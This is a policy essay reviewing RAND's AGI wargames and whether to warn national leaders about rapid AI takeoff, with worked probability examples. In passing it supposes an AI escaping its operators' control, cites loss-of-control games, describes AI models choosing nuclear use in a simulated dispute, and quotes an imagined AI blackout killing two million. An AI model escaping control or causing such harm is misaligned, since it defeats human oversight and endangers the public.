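*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. The scenario begins with US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

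Rich Girven of RAND says the programme ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in roughly its first year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders playing for a combined 1,400 hours or more. Each run lasts two hours, so there were 13 or 14 players per run on average, and about 80 people probably played Two Moonshots.

The players had to decide whether to believe the Chinese deadline and the American company's claim. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and they discussed giving those companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also argued about how the United States would be worse off if China reached AGI first.

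Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

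Predd and colleagues also found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. A player who takes AGI to mean software that can do most office work may think the government has years to respond, while one who takes it to mean a system that can run AI research by itself may think it has weeks. So two players could agree about what the company had built and still disagree about whether to skip the usual reviews.

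Skipping normal reviews would be risky in this scenario because both of its claims might be false. A review gives an analyst in another department the chance to point out that the 12-month deadline is implausible, or that a company asking for public money has a reason to announce AGI early.

### Other exercises

RAND's players were also willing to escalate in Cyber Surprise, a scenario RAND ran six times in 2025. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the players as RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, China has built an AI that finds and repairs software flaws, and American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence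 points to Beijing, but the AI might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. Some proposed stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in power. They also complained that they had little reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do, or even about how advanced comparable American models were. Their preference for sabotage fits the earlier threshold example, in which covert sabotage required much less confidence than a military strike.

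*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario about losing control of AI. Players stressed capabilities and plans that the government would need to have ready before such a crisis. RAND's later *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* pools the results of 26 games on the same danger, played between June 2025 and February 2026, and also collects the capabilities and plans that players thought necessary.

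The rivalry with China came up even when the crisis was economic. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, typically with 10 to 16 players. The players included former officials, business leaders and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. They worried that adopting AI fast enough to keep up with China would worsen unrest at home, but that slowing down would make the country lose economic and political ground, and they found no easy way to avoid both.

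Breakwater, another RAND game, comes closest to examining how belief in a rapid takeoff would change a government's behaviour. Its designers want to know when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how beliefs about the path and timing of AI affect the risks they will take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays, so Breakwater is better treated as a source of ideas to test than as a set of findings. The same is true of Tsunami, a game about how national leaders would handle AGI amid economic, military and cultural pressures. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) draws lessons about both game design and how states might behave.

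### How far to trust the results

Players in a crisis exercise face no retaliation if they recommend sabotage, which could make them bolder than real officials. They also have no voters to face, which could make them readier to compromise with China. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* argues that games with human players have a strong bias towards action, which would mean that the games overstate how readily governments would attack. Players have set aside time to manage a crisis, so they probably don't want to spend it recommending patience.

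The central finding of Two Moonshots also has a statistical weakness, because nobody assigned the players their beliefs at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 players are hawks and 40 are doves. 80% of the hawks and 20% of the doves recommend an aggressive response, whether or not they believe in a first-mover advantage. Three-quarters of the hawks and a quarter of the doves believe in one. The believers are then 30 hawks and 10 doves, and 26 of these 40 (65%) recommend aggression. Among the 40 nonbelievers, 14 (35%) recommend it. Belief appears to nearly double the rate of aggression, although in this example it has no effect.

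It probably has some effect, since the theory of preventive war predicts one and the players cited their views on first-mover advantage as reasons for their recommendations. But people often choose reasons to fit a policy they already like.

Small changes in a game's rules can matter as much as the players' beliefs. In an experiment that War on the Rocks describes, AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They avoided war when they set their own aims, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, and AI models may not behave like people. But in exercises with human players too, a committee told to protect America's lead might choose differently from one told to prevent a catastrophe, even if both hold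 the same beliefs about takeoff.

In 1962, RAND staff played SAFE, a game about planning American and Soviet forces, six times. A later RAND report, *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975), compared the forces the players had planned for the next ten years with the ones the two countries built. Where they differed, two of the main reasons were unforeseen changes in policy and in technology. SAFE was meant for orientation rather than forecasting, and Girven likewise describes the aim of the AGI exercises as preparedness, not prediction.

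These exercises are therefore poor evidence of how likely an attack is, but they are better at showing what a government would lack. Players in different scenarios, with different views about China, repeatedly found that they couldn't check claims about what an AI system could do. That finding doesn't depend on why some players were more aggressive than others, and it agrees with the 2026 survey of security practitioners.

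A better test of beliefs would give randomly chosen groups different briefings before the same crisis. One group might hear that takeoff will last five months and another five years, while both hear the same thing about military advantage. A clear result would require many groups. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes how little testing there has been of arguments that AI makes crises less stable.

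### Whether to tell leaders

Clark thinks RAND's work on preventive attack shows a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to leaders how powerful AI may become, and perhaps make war more likely, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark doesn't think the choice is settled, even though most people would immediately say it's crazy to keep leaders uninformed.

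The main argument for informing leaders is that they can't prepare for something they don't expect. Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official who directs RAND's work on emerging risks, argues this in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). He doesn't know whether AGI is near, but thinks its consequences would be so large that the government should avoid being surprised. He also says that the technologists warning about it don't know quite enough about national security, while many security experts don't know where the technology may be going. If so, leaders will probably get a worse account from someone else if careful people don't inform them.

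One argument against persuading leaders is that a leader who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has no reason to bomb a data centre over it. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race that China doesn't yet seem intent on. Mitre himself warns that a crash programme to reach AGI might spur China to start one, so an American president who was persuaded might soon persuade Xi too.

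Persuading security officials could also change who controls AI at home. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* describes American officials considering whether to restrict open models, limit access to the best systems to trusted partners, and move control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. He thinks the security risks are real and that government will inevitably take more control, but fears that this could concentrate power in ways that are hard to undo.

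However, leaders' disbelief keeps the peace only until they change their minds, which may happen soon. Most of the practitioners in the 2026 survey already expect AGI-like systems by 2032, and some of them presumably brief people who brief the president. Disbelief also does nothing to prevent an AI from escaping its makers' control, which could happen without a war.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance of a rapid takeoff in the next few years, and that a takeoff would end in disaster 20% of the time if the government were unprepared and 10% of the time if it were prepared. If the leader would otherwise never come to believe in takeoff, warning her now lowers the overall chance of disaster by 3 percentage points. If a war would be about as bad as that disaster, the warning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of war by less than 3 points.

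Now suppose that if takeoff begins and nobody has warned her, there is an 80% chance that she finds out partway through, and that finding out then raises the chance of war by 10 points. Silence then adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 10, or 2.4 points, to the overall chance of war. An early warning is worthwhile if it adds less than 5.4 points. But if the chance of takeoff is only 5%, the limit falls to 0.9 points, because the warning would usually add a risk of war over something that wasn't going to happen. People who think takeoff is unlikely therefore have a much stronger reason to worry about alarming leaders than people who expect it soon.

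The example assumes that finding out late is especially dangerous. Cyber Surprise gives this some support, because its players had to decide quickly, with little information and no plan. But RAND didn't compare them with a group that had spent a year thinking about the problem, so the exercise can't show that more time would have made them calmer.

Nuclear history gives a better reason to think it might. In the podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller recalls that the superpowers feared surprise attacks in the 1950s, but by the late 1960s each could be reasonably confident that its weapons would survive one, and crises became less intense. His colleague David Frelinger adds that a leader could then safely put off a decision until the next day. Both countries had fully believed in nuclear weapons throughout, but it took them years to build forces that could survive an attack. A government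 that learned of an intelligence explosion in the middle of it wouldn't have time to prepare in the same way.

The founders of Gladstone AI, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, have briefed US officials on AI risk and expect leaders to recognize that risk late. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview, Jeremie Harris imagines an AI cutting off power to 93 million people for a month and killing two million. He expects Trump would then meet Xi and demand that China stop, but says nobody has the technology to confidently verify that it had. Without that technology, the leaders might be unable to trust each other even if they agreed on what they wanted.

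Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also expect haste to produce bad policy. They want the government to be able to set thresholds for dangerous automated research and steer companies that cross them away from the riskiest work. They think the government won't be able to do this without preparation, and that a public backlash could instead lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

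### Speed, dominance and loss of control

Clark suggests that future conflict over AI probably depends mainly on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI will transform the world. But leaders can hold several different beliefs about AGI, and not all of them make a leader more likely to attack.

Believing that AI will advance quickly mainly affects how soon a leader acts. In Two Moonshots, a player in a hurry might have wanted to outrun China or to negotiate with it, depending on what else she believed. But speed makes negotiation harder, because it leaves less time to punish cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rivals that decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Once the rivals believe AGI is near, the only penalties that might still deter violations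 are those that would matter after it arrived. A warning about speed is therefore most useful while both countries still think they have a few years, because they can use that time to build inspection systems.

Persuading a leader that the winner will dominate everyone else is much more dangerous. Mueller warns against treating AI as a race in which one state inevitably ends up ruling the world, and Frelinger speaks of "self-induced fears" that make both countries unpredictable. The evidence for this belief is also weaker than the evidence for speed, since Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons could hold even if AI improved very fast. Yet spreading it is tempting, because a company that wants public money, or an activist who wants a president's attention, will probably get further by talking about a Chinese victory than about training methods. Someone who uses that argument to promote safety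 research may end up building support for a race instead.

Fear of losing control is more likely to lead to cooperation, as it did among the safety-minded players in Two Moonshots. But as the earlier payoff table showed, this fear restrains a race only if both governments have it. A leader who thought only her rival was careless might want to sabotage the rival's project while continuing her own. The warning should therefore go to both Beijing and Washington, and cover both American and Chinese AI.

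Nobody can fully control what a leader concludes. If a scientist tells the president that AI will soon automate AI research and says nothing about war, the president will ask the Pentagon what it means for war. The scientist would do better to raise the subject herself and explain why a fast takeoff might not give anyone a decisive advantage, and why that view might be wrong. This is also more honest than hiding the forecast or exaggerating the threat from China to get the president's attention.

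Some of the most useful preparations don't require the president to believe in takeoff. Fist and colleagues look for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. The RAND model suggests that requiring companies to report incidents, registering large stocks of chips and auditing data centres would also make a later agreement with China possible, because a government has to see what its own companies are doing before it can prove to anyone else that they have stopped. A president who thinks AI is mainly a hacking problem could accept all of these measures. She would have to believe much more to hold back the leading American company for a year, but by then she could ask her own inspectors whether the company's forecasts were true.
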